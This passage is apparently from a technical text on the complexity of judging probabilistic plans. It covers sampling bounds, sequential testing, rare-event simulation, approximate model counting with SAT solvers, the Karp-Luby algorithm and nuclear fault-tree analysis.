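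f(G) · ‖B‖^o(w / log w),

then ETH would be false. Here w is the treewidth, ‖B‖ is the size of the network, and f can be any computable function of its graph G. Since ETH is in fact false, the theorem no longer rules out such an algorithm. This claim of necessity has therefore lost its support, although nobody has shown that it is wrong.

The other half of the claim, that a small treewidth is sufficient, never depended on ETH. Deciding whether an event has positive probability is NP-hard, so there is still no polynomial-time algorithm that works for all networks unless P equals NP. But the evidence that the exponent in the running time must grow almost in proportion to the treewidth no longer holds.

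Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already proved a different form of necessity in 2008. They showed that, for yes/no variables, no family of graphs with growing treewidth allows fast computation for every choice of probabilities. They assumed that NP problems do not all have polynomial-size circuits, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. They also assumed that every graph of large treewidth contains a fairly large grid, meaning that one can obtain the grid by deleting and merging parts of the graph. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved the second assumption.

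The argument is that any graph that can be drawn without crossing lines fits into a large enough grid. A fast method for even one family of graphs with growing treewidth would therefore solve all problems on graphs drawn without crossings, including some that are NP-hard. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also used ETH to give explicit exponential lower bounds, and only these bounds have lost their support.

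Other classifications of the problem don't involve ETH. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) measured a network's difficulty by its number of variables and by a quantity similar to treewidth for directed graphs. They proved that the resulting problems are complete for two new classes, which they defined by adding majority questions to existing classes, as PP does for NP.

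## Estimating the success probability by simulation

The exact methods slow down when many variables depend on one another, but a program can still simulate random runs of the plan quickly. It keeps only the current state and uses the decision trees to draw the next one, with one random draw per variable. A plan with 20 variables and 10 steps takes at most 200 draws per run. Each run ends in a goal state with probability p, the plan's success probability, so the fraction of successful runs estimates p.

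### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of this estimate. After k independent runs, the fraction of successes is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²), and the same holds for being too low. To keep the total chance of a bad estimate below δ, it is enough that

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is an additive error, a fixed distance from the true value. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, ln 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. The plan with 20 variables and 10 steps then needs at most 3.7 million random draws, which is little work for a computer. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of variables, states or steps, which affect only the time per run.

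Increasing precision takes many more simulation runs than increasing confidence. Lowering the chance of a bad estimate from 5% to one in a million raises the number of runs needed only to 72,544, but reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it to more than 1.8 million.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against using Hoeffding's bound to estimate probabilities, because it requires more runs than necessary, and recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval instead. At 95% confidence, this interval leaves out a value of p only if a number of successes at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have had a probability below 2.5%. Estimating p to within 0.01 then takes at most 9,701 runs. The interval is also much narrower when p is close to 0 or 1. If 20 out of 20 runs succeed, it extends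 from 0.83 to 1, while Hoeffding's bound guarantees only that p is above about 0.70.

The two five-step plans for the sand castle differ by 1/64 in their probability of success. Estimating each probability to within half that gap takes 30,220 runs per plan. Each estimate may still miss by more than that with probability 5%, so the chance that at least one misses can be close to 10%. About 35,900 runs per plan bring that chance down to 5%. If the builder only wants to know which plan is better, 12,271 runs per plan are enough to rank them correctly with 95% confidence, because Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the difference between the two fractions of successful runs. Simulation is unnecessary for a model with four states, but the counts would be the same for two plans in a model with a thousand variables and the same gap.

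### Why this does not contradict PP-completeness

In the hardest cases of plan evaluation, p is within 1/2^n of the threshold, where n is the number of variables in the underlying formula. Sampling takes a number of runs proportional to 4^n in these cases. With 20 variables and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound gives about eight trillion runs, although the formula has only about a million assignments to try.

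According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, estimating an unconditional probability is PP-hard if the additive error has to be below 1/2^(n+1), because rounding the estimate then gives the exact value. If the error may be as large as 1/n^c for some fixed c, forward sampling takes polynomial time.

The problem stays hard for errors well above 1/2^n. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) proves that counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables remains #P-complete even if the count may be wrong by up to 2^(n/2−2). The proof squares the count so that the exact value can be recovered despite the error. For example, the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) has four satisfying assignments. Add a new variable z and require the formula to hold only when z is true.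 The eight assignments with z false also satisfy the new formula, for a total of 12. Joining this formula to a copy of itself in fresh variables gives 12² = 144 satisfying assignments over eight variables. The permitted error is 2^(8/2−2) = 4, so the estimate lies between 140 and 148. Its square root rounds to 12, and subtracting 8 gives the original count of 4. The permitted error is still an exponentially small share of all assignments, so the result does not apply to simulation with an error of 0.01.

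The tolerance around the threshold makes the problem easier, not the permission to be wrong occasionally. Chakraborty and colleagues also showed that threshold questions stay hard for programs that may give a wrong answer with a small probability, if they must handle values of p arbitrarily close to the threshold. Given an oracle that answers such questions with a small probability of error, a randomised polynomial-time program could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

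### Evaluation with a tolerance

Suppose that a reviewer wants the answer "yes" if p is at least t + ε and "no" if p is at most t − ε, and accepts either answer in between. A program can simulate the plan k times and answer "yes" if the fraction of successes is above t. This answer can be wrong only if the fraction is off by at least ε in one particular direction, so

k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

runs are enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 14,979. The method takes polynomial time as long as 1/ε is at most polynomial in the size of the input, as it is for any fixed ε. Plan evaluation with such a tolerance is therefore in BPP, or strictly speaking in the version of BPP for promise problems, which are problems where some inputs have no prescribed answer.

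The simulation also gives some indication of whether p falls between t − ε and t + ε. Budde and colleagues describe how to turn any sound confidence interval into a test with three possible results. The result is "yes" if the whole interval lies above the threshold, "no" if it lies below, and "unknown" otherwise. If the error is 0.01 and the result is "unknown", the reviewer can be 95% confident that p is within 0.02 of the threshold. More runs may then give a "yes" or "no", unless p equals the threshold or is extremely close to it.

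### Existence with a tolerance, and the class MA

The same tolerance makes plan existence easier to decide. The answer should be "yes" if some plan within the size bound has a success probability of at least t + ε, and "no" if every plan within the bound has a success probability of at most t − ε. Someone who claims that a good plan exists can present it, and a reviewer can check it by simulation.

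Problems of this kind form the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He sends Arthur a short proof, which Arthur checks with a randomised polynomial-time program. If the right answer is yes, some proof must convince Arthur with probability at least 2/3, and if it is no, every proof must fail to convince him with probability at least 2/3. MA is thus NP with a randomised check. In plan existence, the plan is the proof. (As with BPP, this is the version of the class for promise problems.)

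Allowing a tolerance leaves the problem NP-hard, because finding a plan is NP-hard even when all actions are deterministic. All success probabilities are then 0 or 1, so a tolerance of, say, 0.1 around a threshold of 1/2 makes no difference. The problem is also MA-hard, because the planning model for E-MAJSAT can be adapted so that the set actions encode Merlin's proof and *evaluate* simulates Arthur's coin tosses and computes his verdict.

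MA lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while NP^PP contains the whole hierarchy by Toda's theorem. If the two classes were equal, the hierarchy would collapse. Many complexity theorists also expect that pseudorandom numbers can replace Arthur's coin tosses, which would make MA equal to NP. So with a tolerance, searching for a plan is still hard, but checking each candidate no longer requires an exact count.

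A planner can remove the randomness before starting the search by drawing a list of k coin-toss sequences once and testing every plan on that list. For a single plan, the success rate on the list differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2kε²). With ten possible actions at each of a hundred steps, there are 10^100 plans, so the probability that this happens for at least one plan is at most 10^100 times that bound. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, so about 46,800 toss sequences are enough for ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence. Deciding whether some plan succeeds on more than a given share of a fixed list is an ordinary NP problem. A SAT solver could in principle solve it, although the formula would contain a copy of the model's rules for every step of every toss sequence.

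The reviewer should run new simulations of the chosen plan instead of adopting the planner's estimate, which is biased upward if the planner chose the plan that did best in simulation. For example, if a planner tries 1,000 plans that each succeed with probability 1/2, and simulates each of them 100 times, the highest success rate will be around 0.66 by luck alone. The new runs remove this bias, and 18,445 of them are again enough for an error of 0.01, however many plans the planner tried.

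### When the probability is conditional on an observation

Reviewers sometimes need to reassess a plan after learning something about its progress. Suppose that the builder follows the plan dig, dig, dig, erect, erect, and somebody reports after the fourth step that there is no castle yet, without mentioning the moat. Without the report, the probabilities at that point are 10/32 for neither a moat nor a castle, 7/32 for a moat only and 15/32 for a castle. Given that there is no castle, a moat has probability 7/17, and the last step succeeds with probability 7/17 × 1/2 + 10/17 × 1/4 = 6/17, or about 0.35.

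A program can estimate this by rejection sampling, which discards all runs that don't match the report and computes the fraction of successes among the rest. Here it keeps 17 of every 32 runs on average, so collecting 18,445 useful runs takes about 34,700 runs. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the observation's probability. If that probability is one in a million, the program needs about 18 billion runs.

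The difficulty disappears if the observation reveals the whole state, because the program can start its simulation from that state. If the observation is partial, the program has to compute which hidden states could have led to it and how likely each of them is.

Estimating a probability conditional on an observation can be as hard as satisfiability. Suppose that *evaluate* also sets off an alarm if its random assignment satisfies the formula, and that a false alarm occurs independently with probability 1/4^n. We want to know the probability that the assignment satisfies the formula, given that the alarm has gone off. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this probability is 0. If the formula has at least one satisfying assignment, a true alarm has probability at least 1/2^n, so the conditional probability is at least 1 − 1/2^n. For formulas with six or more variables, even an estimate with an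 error of 0.49 would distinguish the two cases. Forward simulation is impractical because it takes around 2^n runs to produce a single alarm when there are only a few satisfying assignments.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved this kind of hardness for Bayesian networks in 1993. According to Kwisthout, their theorem shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any additive error below 1/2, even with only one observed variable and no variable depending directly on more than three others. Huggins (2013) adds in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that randomised algorithms fail too, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that errs only by missing some "yes" answers.

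An unrolled plan is a Bayesian network, but simulation works for plans and not for Bayesian networks in general, because a query to a network may be conditioned on an observation. Without an observation, a program can draw the variables in order of time, and every run is useful. A conditional probability is the probability of success and the observation together, divided by the probability of the observation. Simulation can estimate both probabilities to within 0.01, but if both are smaller than 0.01, the estimates give almost no information about their ratio.

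*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993; journal version 1996) gives hardness results that do not depend on observations. Roth reduced several forms of reasoning under uncertainty to counting satisfying assignments, and showed that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted formulas he considered. These include formulas without negations and formulas with very short clauses, even though finding one satisfying assignment for them is easy. The results concern relative error, where the estimate must be within a given percentage of the true count. If a plan succeeds with probability 2^−40, simulation will almost certainly give an estimate of 0, which has an additive error of only 2^−40 but a relative error of 100%.

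Conditional probabilities can also be approximated efficiently in some networks. The hardness results allow conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, according to the abstract of Dagum and Luby (1997), *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability over all settings of the variables it depends on. If the ratio between the two is bounded for the whole network and only a few variables are observed, a randomised algorithm can approximate the conditional probability in polynomial time. One way to see why is to have a program fix the observed variables at their observed values in each run and weight the run by the probability of those values. If the ratio is at most 4 and there are three observed variables, the weights differ by a factor of at most 64, so a few rare runs can't dominate the result, even if the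 observation itself is very unlikely.

Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard, and planning models contain a lot of it. In the sand-castle model, *erect* leaves the castle missing with probability 3/4, 1/2 or 0, depending on the situation, so the ratio of the largest probability to the smallest is already infinite.

### Deciding when to stop

Statistical model checking uses random simulation to verify properties of probabilistic systems. Budde and colleagues note that it needs only constant memory and easily beats exhaustive tools in competitions that accept its kind of guarantee. Much of the research is about sequential methods, which decide during the simulation whether to continue.

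The classic method for threshold questions is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After every run, it compares how likely the results so far are under two hypotheses, p = t + ε and p = t − ε. With t = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, each success multiplies the ratio of these likelihoods by 0.51/0.49, and each failure divides it by the same number. To keep the chance of a wrong answer at 5%, the test stops when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19, which happens once the numbers of successes and failures differ by 74.

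| Success probability | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93 |
| 0.6 | 370 |
| 0.51 | about 3,340 |
| 0.5 | 5,476 |

Hoeffding's bound gives 14,979 simulations in every case. The test saves the most simulations when the plan is clearly good or clearly bad, and the reviewer doesn't need to know beforehand that it is. The test's guarantee covers only values of p outside the interval from 0.49 to 0.51, the same tolerance as before.

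It is much harder to decide when to stop sampling. Computing a confidence interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough is unsound, because the width of the interval is not independent of the error in the estimate. For example, the textbook interval has zero width if all runs so far have succeeded. If the success probability is 0.9, the first ten runs all succeed 35% of the time, and a program that checked the interval at that point would stop and report that the plan is certain to succeed. More careful versions of the procedure are unsound for the same reason.

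Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a sound method. Of the ten that choose the number of runs to reach a given precision, only two did, and both used the Hoeffding bound, which requires more runs than necessary. For expected rewards, they tested the procedure that stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough on 44 benchmark problems. Its intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but in the worst case they did so only 72% of the time. They built sound methods into their own tool, modes, which calculates the necessary number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval.

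Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain why repeated checking fails even if the interval is sound for every fixed number of runs. A 5% chance of error at each check adds up over many checks. If the intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√k, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that one will eventually exclude the true value. Dividing the permitted error among the checks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on, fixes this but makes the later intervals wider than necessary. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all simultaneously contain the true value, so a program can stop at any time.

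Kueffner and colleagues tested such sequences on decision processes whose transition probabilities the program has to learn from samples. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. A reviewer with a known model has an easier task, since each run directly shows whether the plan succeeded, but has the same reason not to stop sampling just because the estimate looks good.

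Simulation also helps with the budget questions that are PP-hard to answer exactly. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for expected rewards, applies to the whole distribution of a random quantity. If a program records the total cost of each of 18,445 runs, then with 95% confidence the observed share of runs within budget is within 0.01 of the true probability for every budget simultaneously. The reviewer can find the smallest budgets that cover 94% and 96% of the runs, and the 95% value-at-risk lies between them. These two budgets may be far apart if few runs have costs in that range.

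## Small failure probabilities: relative accuracy and provable bounds

An additive error of 0.01 is small for a plan that succeeds about half of the time, but far too large when failure would be a disaster and the reviewer wants its probability to be below one in a million. If a plan fails with probability 10^−6, the 18,445 runs that guarantee an additive error of 0.01 will contain no failure 98% of the time. The estimate is then 0, but the guarantee only ensures that the true value is below 0.01, ten thousand times the permitted risk. The reviewer needs a small relative error, such as 10% of the true value, or a proven upper bound.

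### How many runs a small risk requires

If each run fails with probability p, then n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 10^−6, this falls to 5% after about 2,996,000 runs, so three million runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million. The general version, which statisticians call the rule of three, is that 3/n is an upper bound on the risk with 95% confidence after n runs without a failure.

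If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below three in a million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and concludes that the rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as the driving conditions stay the same. But a car with exactly that failure rate would get through a million miles without a failure 37% of the time.

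A plan has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. A plan with a failure probability of 10^−7 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million runs. A reviewer who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 4.74 million runs.

Estimating a small failure probability p takes longer than bounding it. Estimating p to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384/p runs, or 384 million when p is 10^−6. For the plan with 20 variables and 10 steps, that means up to 77 billion random draws. Each tenfold reduction in p multiplies the number of runs by ten.

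### Importance sampling and splitting

Suppose a plan relies on data stored on three disks. Each disk fails during the plan with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and the plan fails if all three do. The risk is 0.01³ = 10^−6.

In importance sampling, the program makes rare events more common and corrects for this afterwards. It might simulate each disk with a failure probability of 1/2, so that one run in eight loses all three. Each of these runs counts as 0.01³/0.5³ = 8 × 10^−6 of a failure, because losing all three disks is that much less likely in reality than in the simulation. The average is 1/8 × 8 × 10^−6 = 10^−6, which is the true probability, and about 2,700 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%.

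The weights make the estimate correct on average for any choice of simulated probabilities that leaves every failure possible. However, *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that it is easy to find cases in which importance sampling is much worse than ordinary simulation. Suppose that in the disk example a fire can also destroy all three disks, with probability 10^−6, but this cause is overlooked, so the program leaves its probability unchanged. The true risk is now about 2 × 10^−6. There is a 99.7% chance that 2,700 runs will include no fire, in which case the program will report about half the true risk and nothing in the results will suggest a problem. If a fire occurs in a run where the disks would otherwise have survived, that run has a weight of 7.8 and raises the estimate to almost 0.003. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but the variance per run is nearly four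 times that of ordinary simulation.

Splitting copies the runs that come close to failure, without changing the probabilities. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) explains it with three coin tosses, where the event of interest is three heads. The program might make seven copies of a run that starts with heads, then five copies of each of those whose second toss is also heads. Each observation of three heads then counts as 1/35.

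In the Fixed Effort variant, the program begins each stage with a fixed number of runs, starting from states reached in the previous stage. If it simulates the three disks in turn, a run gets through each stage with probability 0.01, and about 114,000 short runs per stage give a relative error of 10%. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the levels at which the program copies runs. These levels are determined by an importance function, which rates how close each state is to failure, and a good one is hard to find. The 2019 paper constructs one automatically from the structure of the system. But no importance function helps with the fire, because the fire leads straight from an ordinary state to failure, with no intermediate level at which to copy the run.

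### Telling zero from non-zero

Neither method provides a number of runs that guarantees a given relative error for every plan, and no polynomial-time method can offer such a guarantee unless P equals NP. The plan that executes *evaluate* once for a formula has a positive probability of success exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An estimate within 50% of the true value is 0 if the true value is 0 and positive otherwise, so a polynomial-time program that produced such estimates would solve SAT in polynomial time. Estimates that could be wrong by a factor of a million would also be enough. A program that occasionally failed would still give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm.

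The same holds for failure probabilities, since we can count a satisfying assignment as a failure. Knowing that the risk is positive doesn't help either. Suppose the plan also fails for an unrelated reason with probability 1/4^n, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables, the risk is then below 10^−60 if the formula is unsatisfiable and above 10^−31 if it is satisfiable, so even a very rough estimate of the risk would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

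Few reviewers care about risks this small. If only risks above some fixed level matter, ordinary simulation can estimate them to within 10% in polynomial time. For a level of 10^−9, this takes up to 384 billion runs. The NP-hardness result applies to methods that must work however small the probability is.

### Approximate counting with an NP oracle

Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a randomised program with an NP oracle can count satisfying assignments to within any fixed percentage in polynomial time. The method uses random parity constraints, also called XOR constraints. Each one requires the number of true variables in a random subset to be odd or even, chosen with equal probability. Any assignment meets such a constraint with probability 1/2, so each constraint removes about half of the satisfying assignments. One can therefore estimate how many there were from the number of constraints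 it takes to remove them all.

*Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) makes this precise in a lemma. If a formula has at least 8 · 2^l satisfying assignments, at least one of them meets l random constraints with probability at least 1 − 8/49, or about 84%. If it has at most 2^l/8, the expected number that meet all l constraints is at most 1/8, and so is the probability that any do. By repeating the test for each l and taking the majority answer, the program finds the count to within a factor of 16. To reduce this error, it joins many copies of the formula, each with its own variables. With 280 copies, the new formula's count is the 280th power of the original count, so an error of a factor of 16 in the new count becomes an error of only 1% in the original.

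The program can find the right l by binary search, which takes about log n questions for n variables. Stockmeyer proved that fewer are not enough, and Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Approximate Model Counting*. For a fixed relative error there are about n possible answers, one for each order of magnitude, and each yes or no at best halves the number that remain. A real SAT solver also returns a satisfying assignment, which contains n bits instead of one. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that this extra information hardly reduces the number of questions needed, even if the assignment is chosen uniformly at random.

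Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani connected approximate counting with random sampling in 1986. A program that can draw satisfying assignments almost uniformly at random can also estimate how many there are. For (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), it would find that x₁ is true in half of the draws. It then fixes x₁ as true and finds that x₂ is true in half of the remaining draws. With both fixed as true, x₃ is always true. The one remaining assignment is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 of the total, so the formula has four satisfying assignments. For SAT and many other problems, a program that estimates the count can also be used to draw samples, and an NP oracle is enough for both tasks. A reviewer could use such a sampler to draw examples of failing runs, even if failures are too rare for simulation to find any.

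Threshold questions with a relative tolerance are in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, by the same argument that places BPP in the second. Exact counting is probably much harder, because Toda's theorem shows that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to exact counts can solve every problem in the hierarchy.

For a plan, the program counts the coin-toss sequences that lead to failure. It replaces each biased coin with several fair ones, and the constraints involve only the coins. In an unrolled formula, the determined variables make success a tiny fraction of all assignments, but they aren't a problem here because they don't change the number of satisfying assignments.

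### Counters that use SAT solvers

SAT solvers now serve as the oracle. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) introduced ApproxMC, the first program to handle CNF formulas of practical size with a proven error guarantee. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, ApproxMC now routinely handles formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) still calls it the state of the art.

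ApproxMC doesn't continue until no assignments are left. As *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) describes, it adds XOR constraints until the number of remaining assignments falls below a limit, then lists them one by one with the solver. For an estimate within a factor of 1 + ε, the limit is

9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²,

which is about 72 for a factor of 1.8 and about 1,300 for a factor of 1.1. The program multiplies the number of remaining assignments by 2 for each constraint. It repeats the procedure with new constraints and takes the median of the results, since a few bad estimates have little effect on a median.

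Suppose that a plan uses 40 fair coins and fails with probability 10^−6. About 1.1 million of the 2^40 toss sequences then lead to failure, and 14 constraints leave about 67 of them. If exactly 67 remain, the estimate is 67 · 2^14/2^40, or 0.998 × 10^−6. A smaller risk would need fewer constraints, so rarity alone doesn't lengthen the calculation. When ApproxMC finishes, its error guarantee holds for any formula, but it may not finish soon, because the solver may take exponential time to find the remaining sequences or to show that there are no more.

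*Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) compared several programs and found that ApproxMC was the best at projected counting, where it solved 1,041 of 1,182 problems. It was relatively weak at ordinary counting, where it solved 715 problems. Counters of this type did especially well on problems from cryptography and neural network verification, while programs that compile the formula into a circuit did better on software and industrial configurations.

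ApproxMC needs many repetitions to reach high confidence. In *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, Yang and Meel (2023) reduced the number needed by rounding the intermediate estimates. On 1,890 test problems, their program RoundMC solved 204 more than ApproxMC and was four times as fast.

### The Karp-Luby algorithm for listed scenarios

In 1983, Richard Karp and Michael Luby published a simple randomised algorithm that estimates the failure probability of some plans to any relative accuracy in polynomial time, without an oracle. It applies when failure means that at least one of m listed scenarios occurs, and each scenario is a combination of independent events with known probabilities. The condition for failure is then a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs.

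For example, a cooling system might lose power if its backup generator fails (B) while either the grid connection (A) or the transformer (C) is also down. Failure is then "(A and B) or (B and C)". If each event has probability 0.01, each scenario has probability 0.0001. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the probability of each scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its events, and add up the results to get a total S. Here S is 0.0002.
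2. Pick a scenario at random, with probability proportional to its own probability.
3. Make the events in this scenario happen, and draw all other events at random with their usual probabilities.
4. Count the scenarios that now hold. This number L is at least 1. Record 1/L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and multiply the average of the recorded values by S.

In the example, L is 2 if the third event also happens, which has probability 0.01, and 1 otherwise. The average of 1/L is therefore 0.99 + 0.01/2 = 0.995, and the failure probability is 0.0002 × 0.995 = 0.000199. Direct calculation gives the same result, because B has probability 0.01, at least one of A and C has probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and 0.01 × 0.0199 = 0.000199.

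The method is correct because S counts an outcome once for every scenario that holds in it. An outcome with three such scenarios is three times as likely to come up in steps 2 and 3 as it would be if S counted it once, and the value 1/3 corrects for this.

The method is fast because every draw is a failure and the recorded values are never smaller than 1/m. Here they are 1/2 or 1, so 18,445 draws guarantee a relative error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Ordinary simulation would need about 193 million runs. In general, 3m · ln(2/δ)/ε² draws are enough for a relative error of ε, where δ is the permitted chance of a larger error. With m = 1,000 scenarios, 1.1 million draws are enough for a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, whether the risk is 10^−6 or 10^−60.

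*Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) gives a much faster way to do step 4. In each trial, the program draws a random whole number R, which equals r with probability 1/(r(r + 1)), so that R is at least L with probability exactly 1/L. It then goes through the scenarios in a fixed order and abandons the trial as soon as more than R of them hold. The share of trials it completes estimates the average of 1/L. For a relative error of 5% and 95% confidence, it stops after about 3,000 completed trials. With 100,000 variables and as many scenarios, this took 12 seconds, compared with five and a half hours for an older version of the algorithm by Karp, Luby and Neal Madras. With 100 million of each, the new program took a little over six hours.

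### Success, failure and the length of the list

Exact counting is #P-complete for both DNF and CNF formulas, since the number of assignments that satisfy a formula gives the number that don't. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) points out that relative accuracy doesn't carry over in this way, so a good estimate of one number can give a poor estimate of the other. For example, the organiser's event fails if, for some task, both possible helpers stay away. The tasks therefore provide a short list of ways to fail, and the Karp-Luby algorithm can estimate the failure probability to within any chosen percentage. But if the event succeeds with probability 2^−40, the failure estimate will be close to 1 and give almost no information about how small the success probability is. Roth's hardness results apply to the kind of formula that describes the event's success.

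For a plan that succeeds if any one of several listed routes works, the algorithm estimates the success probability instead of the failure probability, and the list of failure scenarios may be exponentially long. Suppose there are 30 routes, and each needs two events that no other route depends on. Each way of choosing one event to fail on every route is a separate failure scenario, so there are 2^30, or about a billion. The probability is still easy to compute in this case because the routes are independent. When routes share events, that calculation may not work, and the list of failure scenarios may still be exponentially long. For compact models in general, even finding a single failure scenario is NP-hard.

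Sometimes a small part of a long list of failure scenarios accounts for nearly all the risk. If the links of a network fail independently, the natural scenarios are its cuts, the sets of links whose loss splits the network in two. A network of n points can have almost 2^(n−1) of them. *Lecture Notes on an FPRAS for Network Unreliability* (Vigoda, 2010) presents David Karger's solution for links that all have the same failure probability. If the probability that the network splits is fairly large, simulation is enough. If it is very small, nearly all of it comes from cuts with few links. There are only polynomially many of these, so a program can list them and apply the Karp-Luby algorithm.

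Omitting a scenario from the list is more dangerous than making the list long. If the listed scenarios have a combined probability of 10^−6 and the list omits one with probability 10^−5, the algorithm will give a precise figure that is about a tenth of the true risk. The list is complete for a given model if the plan cannot fail without a listed scenario occurring, which a reviewer can check with a SAT solver. This check is a coNP problem and may take a long time, but it doesn't require counting.

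The events don't have to be independent. According to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, it is enough for a program to be able to compute each scenario's probability, draw a random outcome in which that scenario occurs, and check whether the scenario occurs in a given outcome. But in a plan with many dependent steps, computing the probability of even one scenario can be as hard as evaluating the whole plan.

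### Bounds that need no simulation

The sum of the scenarios' probabilities is an upper bound on the probability that at least one occurs. This union bound holds whether or not the scenarios are independent. For the cooling system, the bound is 0.0002 and the exact probability is 0.000199. The difference of 0.000001 is the probability that all three events happen, which the sum counts twice.

Subtracting the probability that both scenarios occur, for every pair of scenarios, from the sum gives a lower bound. With only two scenarios, as here, the bound is exact. Suppose that the control unit can fail too (D), again with probability 0.01, so that "B and D" is a third scenario. The sum is now 0.0003. Each of the three pairs of scenarios occurs together with probability 0.000001, so the lower bound is 0.000297. Subtracting only pairs that link all the scenarios without forming a ring, here any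 two of the three, gives 0.000298, a better upper bound than the sum. The exact value is 0.00029701.

The union bound is loose when many scenarios share a cause. If 1,000 scenarios all require the same storm, which has probability 0.001, and each also requires a different device to fail, with probability 1/2, their probabilities sum to 0.5. But none can occur without the storm, so the true risk is at most 0.001. Grouping scenarios by their common events before adding avoids this overestimate.

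A plan without a short list of scenarios may still have a simple upper bound on its risk. Suppose that the plan with three disks has ten steps, and that every working disk fails at each step with probability 0.001. For a state with j working disks and i steps to go, let the bound be (0.001 · i)^j. At the start this is 0.01³ = 10^−6, while the exact risk is 0.987 × 10^−6. A reviewer can verify the bound by checking that it is 1 when no disk works, and that in every other state it is at least as large as its average value after the next step. With two working disks and two steps to go, for example, the bound is 4 × 10^−6 and the average after the next step is 3.996 × 10^−6. If both conditions hold, the risk from any state can't exceed the bound, and the function is called a certificate. A certificate may be hard to find, but checking one, like checking Liberatore's value functions, doesn't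 require summing over all runs.

### Fault trees in nuclear safety

Engineers in the nuclear industry use fault trees to estimate very small risks. The top event is the failure of the whole system. Gates connect it to less serious failures and, at the bottom, to basic events with known probabilities. An OR gate fails if any input fails, an AND gate if all do, and a voting gate if at least k of its N inputs do. For the cooling system, the top event is an AND gate whose inputs are B and an OR gate for A and C.

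*BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any event stops it from being a cut set. The cooling system's minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {B, C}, which are the scenarios on the list. Minimal path sets are the counterpart for success, because the system works if none of the events in such a set happens. The cooling system's minimal path sets are {B} and {A, C}. An example in *BFL* has two minimal cut sets of two events each, with no events in common, and four minimal path sets. With 30 such cut sets, there would be 2^30 minimal path sets.

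Minimal cut sets are useful even without probabilities. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) explains that small cut sets show where a system is weak, because only a few things have to go wrong together for the system to fail. With probabilities, cut sets can also be used to estimate the system's reliability.

More than 60% of the world's nuclear power plants hold licences for the program RiskSpectrum PSA, according to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020). The program uses an optimised version of the classical MOCUS algorithm, which starts with the top event and works downwards. MOCUS replaces an AND gate with all of its inputs in the same set, and an OR gate with a separate set for each input. For the cooling system, this gives first {B, "A or C"} and then {A, B} and {B, C}. MOCUS then deletes any set that contains another. RiskSpectrum handles models with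 tens of thousands of basic events and hundreds of thousands of minimal cut sets.

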